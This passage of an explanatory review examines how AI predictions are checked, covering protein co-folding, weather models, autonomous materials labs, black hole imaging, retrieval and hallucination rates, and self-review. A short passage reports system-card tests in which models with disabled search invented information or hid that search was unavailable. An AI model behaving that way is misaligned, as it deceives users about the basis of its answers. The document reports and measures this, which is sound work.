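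The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule to weaken its binding, the program Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose with one added methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and it left only after the second was added. On this evidence, Chai-1 moved the glucose too early, and the programs that left it in place were right at that step.

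Masters and colleagues suggest that the programs fail because most of their input is unchanged. The programs look up related proteins before they predict, and a protein with eleven changed residues still has the same relatives.

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (2025) provides laboratory measurements for natural binding sites. During a search for drugs against the virus that causes Covid-19, Kim, Correy and colleagues had measured how 557 molecules bind to Mac1, one of the virus's proteins. They had not published the resulting structures, so no program could have trained on them.

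| Program | Molecules placed within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 52% |
| DOCK3.7, which scores physical forces | 41% |

AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate for molecules unlike those in its training data as for similar ones, which is evidence that it was not simply recalling training examples. The protein, Mac1, was not new to the programs, however, since up to 326 of its structures were public before their training cutoffs. The programs also rarely predicted changes in the protein's shape. Part of the protein had twisted in 19 structures, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist for 4 of them, but also for 8 molecules that do not cause it. A loop had swung open by about 8 Å in another 20 structures, and AlphaFold 3 did not predict this for any of them.

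These results, like those of Masters and colleagues, suggest that the programs are good at placing a molecule in a pocket that appeared in their training data but poor at predicting what happens when the pocket changes. A chemist can reasonably use them to plan the next compound in a series, but should be more careful if the compound might reshape the protein.

A second co-folding program is of limited help as a check on AlphaFold 3. Chai-1's errors correlated with AlphaFold 3's at 0.72, compared with only 0.45 for DOCK3.7's. DOCK3.7 may therefore be the more useful second opinion, even though it is less accurate. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores helped somewhat in telling good placements from bad ones, with an area under the curve of 0.76. But AlphaFold 3 gave a confidence score of 86 to one flexible molecule that every program misplaced.

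Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, asks whether the range of structures a program predicts for a protein matches the range of shapes the protein takes in nature. Co-folding programs start from random noise and refine it step by step into a structure, so repeated runs give different results. To see a shape that appears once in 10,000 runs, a researcher would need about 10,000 runs. Hasyim's method keeps the early steps of one run, changes the later random numbers and steers the search towards rare shapes. It then corrects for the steering, so the estimated frequencies are still those of the original program. Hasyim applied the method to Boltz-2 and found physically reasonable changes of shape, but the program was biased towards shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and memorised some structures.

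### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have far more measurements than structural biologists, but their measurements don't cover the whole atmosphere. To fill the gaps, they use reanalysis, which combines past observations from stations, balloons and satellites with a physics-based weather model to produce a complete record of the atmosphere on a regular grid. The record mostly follows the observations where there are many instruments, and is largely the model's output where there are few.

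The leading learned weather models train on a record of past weather called ERA5, and developers usually score them against it too. In 2023 Lam and colleagues reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 targets. Each target combined a quantity such as temperature with a height and a number of days ahead. The test years came after the training years, so GraphCast could not have memorised the answers, but it could have learned ERA5's recurring errors.

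Suppose the ERA5 reanalysis is always 2 degrees too warm in a mountain valley because each grid cell averages over about 30 kilometres. A learned model that reproduces this error will get a perfect score against ERA5 but be 2 degrees wrong by the valley's thermometer. The thermometer is the more independent check, but it measures only one spot, so it can disagree with a correct forecast of the cell's average. It is the better check on forecasts of whether the valley's orchards will freeze, while the reanalysis may be better for forecasts of how a storm will move across a continent.

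Average scores also give little information about the most dangerous weather, because it is rare. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues examined heat, cold and wind that broke the records of the training period. The physics-based forecast was consistently more accurate on these events than GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated temperatures during record heat. Their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the record, as one would expect if they have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

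Sun and colleagues tested this more directly in another 2025 study, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* When they removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, its forecasts of the strongest kind were much too weak. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, so it had generalized from storms elsewhere. These results are more encouraging for predicting events that are new to a region than for predicting events that have never happened anywhere.

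The models in these two studies are several years old, and newer ones may do better. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces the physics-based forecast, has run a learned model alongside it since February 2025. Forecasters can use the learned model for ordinary weather and compare it with the physics-based forecast when record-breaking weather seems possible.

### New materials from an automated laboratory

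Forecasters agree on what a thermometer reading means, but in a dispute over new materials, chemists disagreed about what the same measurements showed.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The researchers gave it the task of making 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Over 17 days the laboratory chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and analysed the products. The paper reports that it made 41 of the compounds.

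The evidence came from X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify what is in the powder, a chemist calculates the pattern that a suspected compound would give and adjusts the details until it matches the measured one. The predicted compounds had no previously measured patterns, so the A-Lab's software used patterns calculated from their predicted structures.

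Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the claimed successes in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought the automated analysis had fitted some patterns badly. The main problem for about two thirds of the claimed compounds was disorder. The calculations had assumed that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two similar elements often share positions at random. Many of these disordered materials were already known.

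An ordered compound and its disordered relative can give almost the same diffraction pattern, apart from a few weak peaks. Suppose the software reports a match for 95% of powders containing the new ordered compound and 80% of those containing the known disordered one. The likelihood ratio of a match is then only about 1.2, so a match hardly helps to tell the two compounds apart. A chemist would have to look for the weak peaks, whose absence would count against the new compound.

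Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the laboratory had made the compounds as reported and offered further analysis in support. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This reply supports the claim of autonomy more than the claims of discovery, because the A-Lab did plan and carry out experiments without people, whatever the powders contained. A claim to have found a new compound depends on what the powders contained, so the quality of the analysis is the main issue there.

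The case shows how Duede's separation can fail. The calculations were supposed to suggest compounds and the X-rays to test those suggestions. But the software interpreted the X-rays using structures from the same calculations, which assumed perfect order, so an error in that assumption would affect both the predictions and the test.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes a more general version of the problem. Scientists traditionally treat measurement as a fixed procedure that gives a value, which they then interpret. When a trained model turns raw data into the value, some of the interpretation has already happened and depends on training data the user may never have seen. Two trained models can therefore measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Žliobaitė adds that explaining why a model gave a particular output may not show whether the output is a valid measurement.

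Measurements may be more trustworthy than predictions even when the conclusions drawn from them are disputed. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's conclusions because the X-ray patterns were available for other chemists to reanalyse.

### Black hole imaging

Astronomers who make images of black holes have no independent picture to compare them with. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines how astronomers decide which images to trust.

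The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that together have the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples one part of the information needed for an image, but there are so few telescopes that most of the information is missing. As a result, many very different images fit the data equally well. Imaging programs select among them by adding assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

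To find out which image features came from the assumptions, the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration analysed the same data with several programs and many settings. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, whose image appeared in 2019, the programs produced a ring but placed its bright spots in different positions, so astronomers do not trust the spots. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the collaboration sorted the possible images into four groups. Three groups showed a ring and one did not, but the results overall strongly favoured a ring.

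The programs' agreement would mean little if they turned everything into a ring. To guard against this, the developers of some of them included disks, crescents and pairs of blobs in the artificial data they used to set the programs up. But the programs all used the same telescope data, so their agreement could not reveal an error in that data. Later observations of M87 provide a partial check, since an image from 2018 data shows a ring of about the same size.

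Doboszewski and Elder find the most troublesome opacity in physical simulations, not in machine learning. To infer a black hole's properties from its image, physicists compare the image with simulations of hot gas in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, they listed eleven observed facts that a good simulation should reproduce. None of the standard simulations reproduced all eleven, though two reproduced the nine that don't concern how the source varies over time. Six less conventional simulations reproduced all eleven at first, but each failed on at least one when physicists ran it for longer.

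Physicists do not know why the simulations fail where they do. The simulations may leave out some physics, one of the eleven facts may be wrong, or someone may have applied it wrongly. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because nobody can tell which of their features cause the successes and failures. These failures do not cast doubt on the ring itself, because the imaging programs did not assume that the simulations were right.

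Some astronomers used PRIMO, a machine learning method, to produce an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images how fine details correlate with coarse features, and it uses those patterns to fill in missing information. It does not use a neural network, and its calculations are fairly transparent. Doboszewski and Elder nevertheless reject conclusions that depend on the extra sharpness, because no other method can confirm details finer than the telescopes can resolve.

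PRIMO's agreement with the 2019 black hole image is weaker evidence than it looks because both use the same observations, and PRIMO's simulations assume a black hole mass that comes partly from the earlier analysis. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which researchers trained the method on random blobs instead of simulated black holes. It still worked, although less efficiently.

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

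- Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities.
- Its users should keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- For familiar kinds of observation, they should first test it against established results.
- For new kinds, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

They see little need to explain how an opaque method works if it meets the relevant conditions. They are thinking mainly of repeated observations of the same two black holes, where data now arrive faster than people can analyse them.

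The condition on training data is hard to satisfy. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated how much matter a simulated universe contains from a single galaxy, with an accuracy of up to 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Each set was large, but nobody knows which, if either, resembles the real universe closely enough.

### The cases compared

| Case | Independence of the check | Range tested | Agreement |
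|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shape | Good where map and prediction disagree, weaker where they agree | Mostly proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently | 90% of very-high-confidence residues within 2 Å |
| Molecules bound to proteins | Good, with unpublished structures | 557 molecules on one familiar protein | 52% to 70% within 2 Å, but few shape changes predicted |
| Weather | Good for station readings, partial for reanalysis | The whole globe, with few record-breaking events | Better than physics on most targets, worse on records |
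| New materials | Poor, since the analysis used the predicted structures | 58 compounds | 41 claimed, none accepted by Leeman and colleagues |
| Black hole images | Different programs, same data | Two black holes | Strong for the ring, poor for bright spots |

The percentages alone are a poor guide to how much to trust each model. The A-Lab's claimed success rate was 71%, and AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly on Mac1. AlphaFold 3's figure is much better evidence, because the crystal structures could have shown its predictions to be wrong, and did for about 30% of the molecules. The A-Lab's analysis would probably have reported many of the same matches even if the compounds had already been known. The black hole images have no success rate, but astronomers have good reason to believe in the ring, because programs with different assumptions could easily have differed on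 it, as they did on the bright spots.

New evidence arrives faster for weather forecasts than for predictions of protein structure. Forecasters can check a prediction for Thursday against that day's temperature readings, and after a few years they will have many more record-breaking days on which to compare the models. Structural biologists have to grow a crystal for each new test, and some proteins will not form one.

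## Whether giving a model evidence before it answers reduces error

When a new measurement is slow or impossible, people can give a model existing evidence before it answers, usually by retrieval. How much this lowers the error rate depends on what the search finds and how the model uses it.

### The steps of retrieval

Lewis and colleagues introduced the standard method, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact. A typical system then goes through five steps, and an error can enter at each:

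1. The system turns the question into a search query. If the pharmacist has confused one drug's name with another's, the query will contain the wrong name.
2. It searches the web or a collection of documents for matching words or for texts with a similar meaning. The document with the answer may be missing from the collection or far down the list of results.
3. It selects a few of the results. These may include an outdated page or one about a different dose.
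4. It inserts text from the selected results into the model's input, next to the question. Space is limited, so it may cut off a passage just before an important exception.
5. The model writes an answer. It may misread the text, ignore it in favour of what it learned in training, or copy a detail that does not apply.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a two-week test in February 2026, in which researchers asked six models with web search about BBC news reports in six languages. The article notes that a failure at any of five steps degrades the answer. For example, a model may find the right document but fail to extract the facts because it had too little training in the document's language. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 77% of the time.

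Sometimes the search tool fails, and the model should then tell the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI disabled models' browsing tools or made them return errors. OpenAI classified 61% of responses from its older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 11% from GPT-5's reasoning version. Earlier models had often invented the information they failed to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as the newer GPT-6 Astra to leave out that search was unavailable. Users therefore cannot assume that an answer is based on retrieved evidence just because the chatbot can search.

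### The same model with and without search

OpenAI built a version of its language model GPT-3 that could search the web. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that this version made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but it also answered much more often. On a test about common misconceptions, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given one standard prompt. The version with search almost always gave an answer and sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

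The benefit of search is largest for short factual questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning version answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can reach 95.1% with web search, which is about as high as a SimpleQA score can meaningfully go. Search suits these questions because each has one short answer that somebody has usually published.

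Longer answers contain many claims, and search may help with only some of them. OpenAI tested five models with browsing on and off, using two public sets of questions. For LongFact, the models wrote detailed accounts of concepts or of particular objects, such as people and places, and for FActScore they wrote biographies of notable people. OpenAI defined the hallucination rate as the share of factual claims that were wrong. To measure it, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each answer and look them up with its own browser.

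| Model | Concepts, without → with browsing | Objects, without → with browsing | Biographies, without → with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reasoning | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 reasoning, mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 reasoning, nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

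Browsing removed between 73% and 86% of the errors in biographies, which are full of dates and places that a small model often gets wrong from memory. It helped much less with accounts of concepts, where most of the models already made few mistakes. The smallest GPT-5 model did not improve on concepts, and o4-mini got slightly worse, the only decline in the 15 comparisons.

Using a better model can also reduce error more than providing evidence. In OpenAI's results for biographies, GPT-5's reasoning version made errors in 3.7% of its claims without browsing, while o3 and o4-mini made errors in more than 5% with browsing.

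The grader was not fully independent of the browsing models. It searched the same web, so it could accept a mistake that a model had copied from there, as in Li's test on satellite images. Browsing therefore probably helps somewhat less than the table suggests. But wrong pages about notable people would have to be very common to account for a fall from 37.7% to 5.1%.

Small differences in the table, such as o4-mini's on concepts, are harder to interpret because they could come from grading. In a separate test on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that a similar grader agreed with people on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, the grader tended to have found more of the real errors. OpenAI also found that 4.5% of the GPT-5 reasoning version's claims in those conversations were wrong even with browsing on, compared with 1% or less on the public question sets. People probably ask about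 many things that the web covers less well than the lives of famous people.

For the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replayed conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The section does not compare results with and without browsing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from search rather than from a better model.

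Google's FACTS benchmark scores models separately on answering from memory, from web search and from a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools helped. It also warns that Google made the benchmark and has the top-ranked model, although Google keeps some questions private and accepts models from other companies.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

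A chatbot that cites its sources may cite one that does not exist, or a real one that does not support its claim. Models that cite from memory often make the first mistake. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, the researcher Asai found that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, and that its predecessor GPT-4o got about twice as many wrong.

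Fan and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with HalluHard, a benchmark of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For all fields except programming, an automatic judge extracts individual claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text where it can.

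A claim counts as a hallucination if the judge cannot confirm the cited source or if the source does not support the claim. A true statement with the wrong citation also counts, so a hallucination rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims are false. In programming, where models rarely cite sources, Fan and colleagues instead counted responses that used nonexistent packages or functions.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 reasoning, without → with search |
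|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped most with questions about research papers and medical guidelines, where Fan and colleagues had written each question from a particular document that a search could find. It helped less with legal questions, most of which come from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study of commercial AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. In one, the model has to decide whether a court should admit a witness's testimony about what a defendant said the night before an alleged assault. A search can find the rule about such testimony, but the model still has to apply it to the facts.

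For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the judge could not confirm the source itself. Subtracting that rate from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source which did not support them:

| Model | Source not confirmed | Real source, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
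| GPT-5.2 reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 reasoning with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the rate at which Claude cited real sources for claims they didn't support, but hardly changed that rate for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model could find the right paper, read little more than its title and summary, and invent the details.

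The errors that remain after a search are harder for readers to catch. The share of GPT-5.2's wrong claims that cited a real source rose from 63% without search to 88% with it. Every claim that passed also cited a real source, so the likelihood ratio for finding that a source exists fell from 1.6 to 1.1. Even after a reader confirmed that the source exists, the claim would be unsupported about half the time. Reading the source would reveal the problem, but most people do not open the links that chatbots give them.

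The judge was also less reliable at assessing whether a reference supported a claim than whether the reference existed. Two people independently assessed more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of questions about whether a reference was right and 87.9% of questions about whether it supported the claim. On the support questions, the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors of this size could change the exact rates, but they are too small to explain Claude's improvement on research papers.

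*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a study of systems that carry out longer research tasks, also found many bad citations. At least one answer lacked support or cited an invalid source in 23% of tasks for OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system tested, and in at least 50% for the others. These figures count whole tasks, so they are not comparable with HalluHard's rates for single claims.

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of its input, and it may treat them as evidence. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. Hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next in the fields that required citations, but fell in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

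A smaller experiment with 350 short questions suggests that models most need evidence when asked about real but obscure works. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks or papers, but guessed more often about real ones that few people had written about. They think the training text contains some information about the obscure works, enough to encourage a guess but too little to make it reliable.

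Current models probably hallucinate less than the two that Fan and colleagues tested with search, which are now about a year old. Within each company's family, the more capable models hallucinated less. Without search or extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 averaged a 58.8% hallucination rate, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### Evidence about another patient

In the experiments so far, the retrieved documents were meant to be about the subject of the question. A system can also retrieve records of similar cases, as when a chemist supplies the solubilities of related compounds. Even an accurate record of a similar case can lead to a wrong answer about the case in question.

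Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested this by asking a model to write reports on 100 chest X-ray examinations under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the image. In the second, it also received radiologists' reports on the three most similar X-rays from other patients. In the third, it received reports chosen because they described different diseases. A separate program then listed the medical findings in each generated report and in the radiologist's report on the same X-ray.

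| What the model received | Clinical score | Reports with an unsupported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.201 | 32% |
| Image and similar patients' reports | 0.402 | 80% |
| Image and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% |

Similar patients' reports doubled the clinical score, yet far more of the model's reports contained a finding that was absent from the radiologist's. Both can happen because of how the score works. It is of a standard type called F1:

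F1 = 2 × correctly reported findings / (all reported findings + all real findings)

Suppose a group of patients has 100 real findings in total. One model reports 45 findings, 15 of them correct, and scores 30 / 145 ≈ 0.21. Another reports 125 findings, 45 of them correct, and scores 90 / 225 = 0.40. The second model's score is roughly double the first's, but it reports 80 false findings instead of 30, and a hospital that looked only at the score would miss this increase.

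Some of the model's own mistakes will match the retrieved reports by chance, because three full reports mention many conditions. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports the model wrote from the image alone with the retrieved texts it would have received but never saw. In 18% of cases, an unsupported finding in the model's report also appeared in those texts. When the model did see the texts, this rose to 76% for texts from similar patients and 98% for texts from mismatched ones, so chance explains only a small part of the overlap.

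The wording is more direct evidence of copying. Of the reports written with similar patients' reports in the input, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in the retrieved text but not in the radiologist's report, compared with none of the image-only reports. The longest copied run had a median length of 17 words, and one was 70 words long. Copied details included a missing breast and the position of another patient's catheter. Because radiologists wrote these phrases, they would sound professional to a doctor.

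The search step supplied much of the wrong material. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no recorded disease, it returned at least one report of disease. Idoko and colleagues explain that the search program measures similarity mainly by anatomy and how the X-ray was taken, and much less by whether the patient is ill. The mix of patients probably contributed too. If 72% of the stored reports described disease, as in the test cases, three reports drawn at random would all be normal only about 2% of the time.

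The similarity score did not predict harm, so using only the most similar X-rays would probably not solve this. Idoko and colleagues divided the cases into four equal groups by similarity. From the least similar group to the most similar, the share of cases with a false finding that also appeared in the retrieved reports was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%.

Choosing reports by disease worked much better in a simulation. Idoko and colleagues kept only the reports that described roughly the same conditions as the patient's. This removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text and none of the useful ones. But the simulation used the radiologist's answer to choose the reports, and a real system would not have that answer. When they used the model's own image-only report instead, the share of real findings that the retrieved text covered fell from 60% to 16%. Such a system therefore needs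 another program that can already recognise diseases fairly well.

These percentages should not be applied to current medical systems. The model, LLaVA-1.5, is small, dates from 2023 and was not designed for radiology, and it missed most of the real findings in every condition. The 100 examinations came from only 27 patients, so many were not independent. The collection held 400 examinations, and a larger one would more often contain a suitable match. A finding counted as "unsupported" if it was absent from the radiologist's report, which may have been incomplete. A newer model may be better at recognising that a report belongs to another patient, but it would still receive unsuitable reports if the search program compared images in the same way.

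### When evidence helps and when it harms

A simple calculation can account for much of the variation in these results. Let *m* be the model's accuracy from memory and *h* the share of questions for which the search finds good evidence. Let *a* be the model's accuracy with good evidence and *b* its accuracy with evidence that is useless or misleading. Then:

accuracy with retrieval = h × a + (1 − h) × b

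If good evidence leads to more right answers than bad evidence does, retrieval helps when

h > (m − b) / (a − b)

The more accurate a model is from memory, the more often a search has to find good evidence to reduce its errors. From memory, o4-mini was right about 62.3% of its claims in biographies and 97.7% of its claims about concepts. If it were right 98% of the time with good evidence and 50% of the time with bad evidence, search would have to find good evidence for more than 26% of the claims to improve the biographies, and for more than 99% to improve the accounts of concepts. This could explain why browsing helped o4-mini so much with biographies and not at all with concepts, though OpenAI did not report how often the searches found good evidence.

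The calculation also shows why copying is so harmful. If a model ignores bad evidence and answers from memory, *b* is close to *m*, and even an occasional good document helps, but if it copies whatever it receives, *b* is close to zero. In the X-ray experiment, 68% of image-only reports had no unsupported finding, compared with 2% when the model received mismatched reports. Even if good evidence had raised the rate to 95%, the search would have had to find it in about 71% of cases to keep the overall rate from falling below 68%. For patients without disease, the search found three normal reports only 14% of the time.

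Retrieval can also help some people and harm others. In 55 of the 100 cases, retrieval helped the X-ray model report a real finding that it had otherwise missed, but for healthy patients it could only add false findings. Suppose retrieval corrects the report for 30% of sick patients and adds a false finding for 40% of healthy ones. In a hospital where 72% of patients are sick, it would correct about 22 reports in 100 and add a false finding to about 11. In a screening programme where 5% are sick, it would correct one or two reports in 100 and add a false finding to 38.

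## Whether checking answers afterwards reduces error

The X-ray model made many of its new mistakes by copying from evidence it received before answering. A check that only accepts or rejects finished answers cannot cause such mistakes. It can still accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and how much it helps depends on how often it does each.

### How many errors get through a check

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before the check, *f* the check's false acceptance rate, and *t* the share of right answers that pass. Of all the answers, a share e × f are wrong and pass, and a share (1 − e) × t are right and pass, so

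share of accepted answers that are wrong = (e × f) / (e × f + (1 − e) × t)

For *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), researchers had a language model list the legal issues and citations in Italian tax-court judgments. The model sometimes listed citations that the judgment did not contain, so they added a filter that searches the judgment for each one. The filter looks for the same text, then for the same standard identifier, then for the same document number and year close together. Two experts in tax law found that 31 of the model's 264 citations from 50 judgments were wrong. The filter removed 29 of these and 7 good ones. Of the 228 that remained, 2 were wrong:

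- wrong before the check: e = 31 / 264 ≈ 11.7%
- wrong citations that pass: f = 2 / 31 ≈ 6.5%
- right citations that pass: t = 226 / 233 ≈ 97.0%
- wrong after the check: 2 / 228 ≈ 0.9%

The likelihood ratio of a pass, t / f, is about 15, which Deeks and Altman would count as strong evidence.

The improvement is smaller for ordinary citations to laws and cases. Twenty of the 31 errors were supposed general principles of law. Twelve of these were phrases from the judgment that the experts did not accept as legal principles, so the model had misclassified them rather than invented them. The filter removed all 20, partly because it keeps only principles on a list written by the same two experts. Among the other 235 citations, 11 were wrong and the filter missed 2, which cut the error rate from 4.7% to 0.9%. Both missed citations combined a number and year from the judgment with the wrong court.

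The filter also checks only whether a citation appears in the judgment. In the experts' view, about a quarter of the citations that passed were irrelevant to the issue the model had listed them for.

The error rate that remains after a check depends heavily on how many answers were wrong to begin with. The next table compares the chemist's laboratory test (f = 10%, t = 95%) with a strict check that accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones.

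| Wrong before the check | Wrong after the laboratory test | Wrong after the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 49% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 91% | 17% |

When most answers are wrong, as they often are when a model attempts very hard problems, a check that rarely accepts wrong answers is worth using even if it also rejects many right ones.

### A model's review of its own answers

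*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) sorts checks by how much they depend on the model that gave the answer. A model's review of its own answer depends completely on that model.

The reviewing model usually rewrites an answer instead of discarding it, so a review can add errors. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net effect:

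change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

The more accurate a model already is, the more right answers it can change to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, at first answered 89% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. On review, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because that amounted to 122 answers corrected and 159 made wrong.

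Early reports that models could correct their own reasoning were too optimistic. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some experimenters had used the known right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Someone who has the right answers doesn't need the model, and the improvement made with them is no evidence that unaided review works.

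In another case, review appeared to help only because the first request was poorly worded. A model had to write text that included certain words, and review raised its score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly at the start, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after review.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how well GPT-4 could judge its own solutions to puzzles. One puzzle was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 accepted 25 of 382 wrong colourings and only 5 of 118 right ones. About 17% of the colourings it accepted were right, compared with 24% of all the colourings, so its approval was slight evidence against a solution.

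Those models are old, and results with newer ones are more mixed. Zhang tested 29 openly available models on yes-or-no questions, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Having the models review their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, and 20 of those 39 involved the yes-or-no questions. Some models improved a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 17% to 43%, although it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones.

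Review works best when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems that required setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list held. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but can be checked by substituting the values. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average and changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On difficult expert questions, the same models gained only 1 to 7 percentage points. The study did not compare review with asking a question several times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt rather than the checking.

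*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a model makes an error because it lacks a fact, reviewing its own answer cannot supply that fact. For example, a chatbot that has never encountered a drug interaction won't discover it by rereading its answer.

Developers can also use a model's review only to decide which answers to withhold, so that the review cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small models on two multiple-choice tests. After answering, each model estimated the probability that its answer was right. Qwen-7B, the best of the five, answered 60% of the science questions correctly. If it gave only the answers it rated most likely to be right, it could answer 46% of them with an error rate of at most 10%. At that error rate, it could answer only 0.3% of the questions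 about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may also assign a high probability to an answer that repeats it.

Phalod compared the review with a number that requires no extra step, the total probability that the model gave to the words of its chosen answer. Using this number at the same 10% error rate, Qwen-7B could answer 33% of the science questions and 12% of the misconception questions. The review was better on one test and much worse on the other. For the smallest model, TinyLlama, the review usually rated wrong answers to the misconception questions above right ones.

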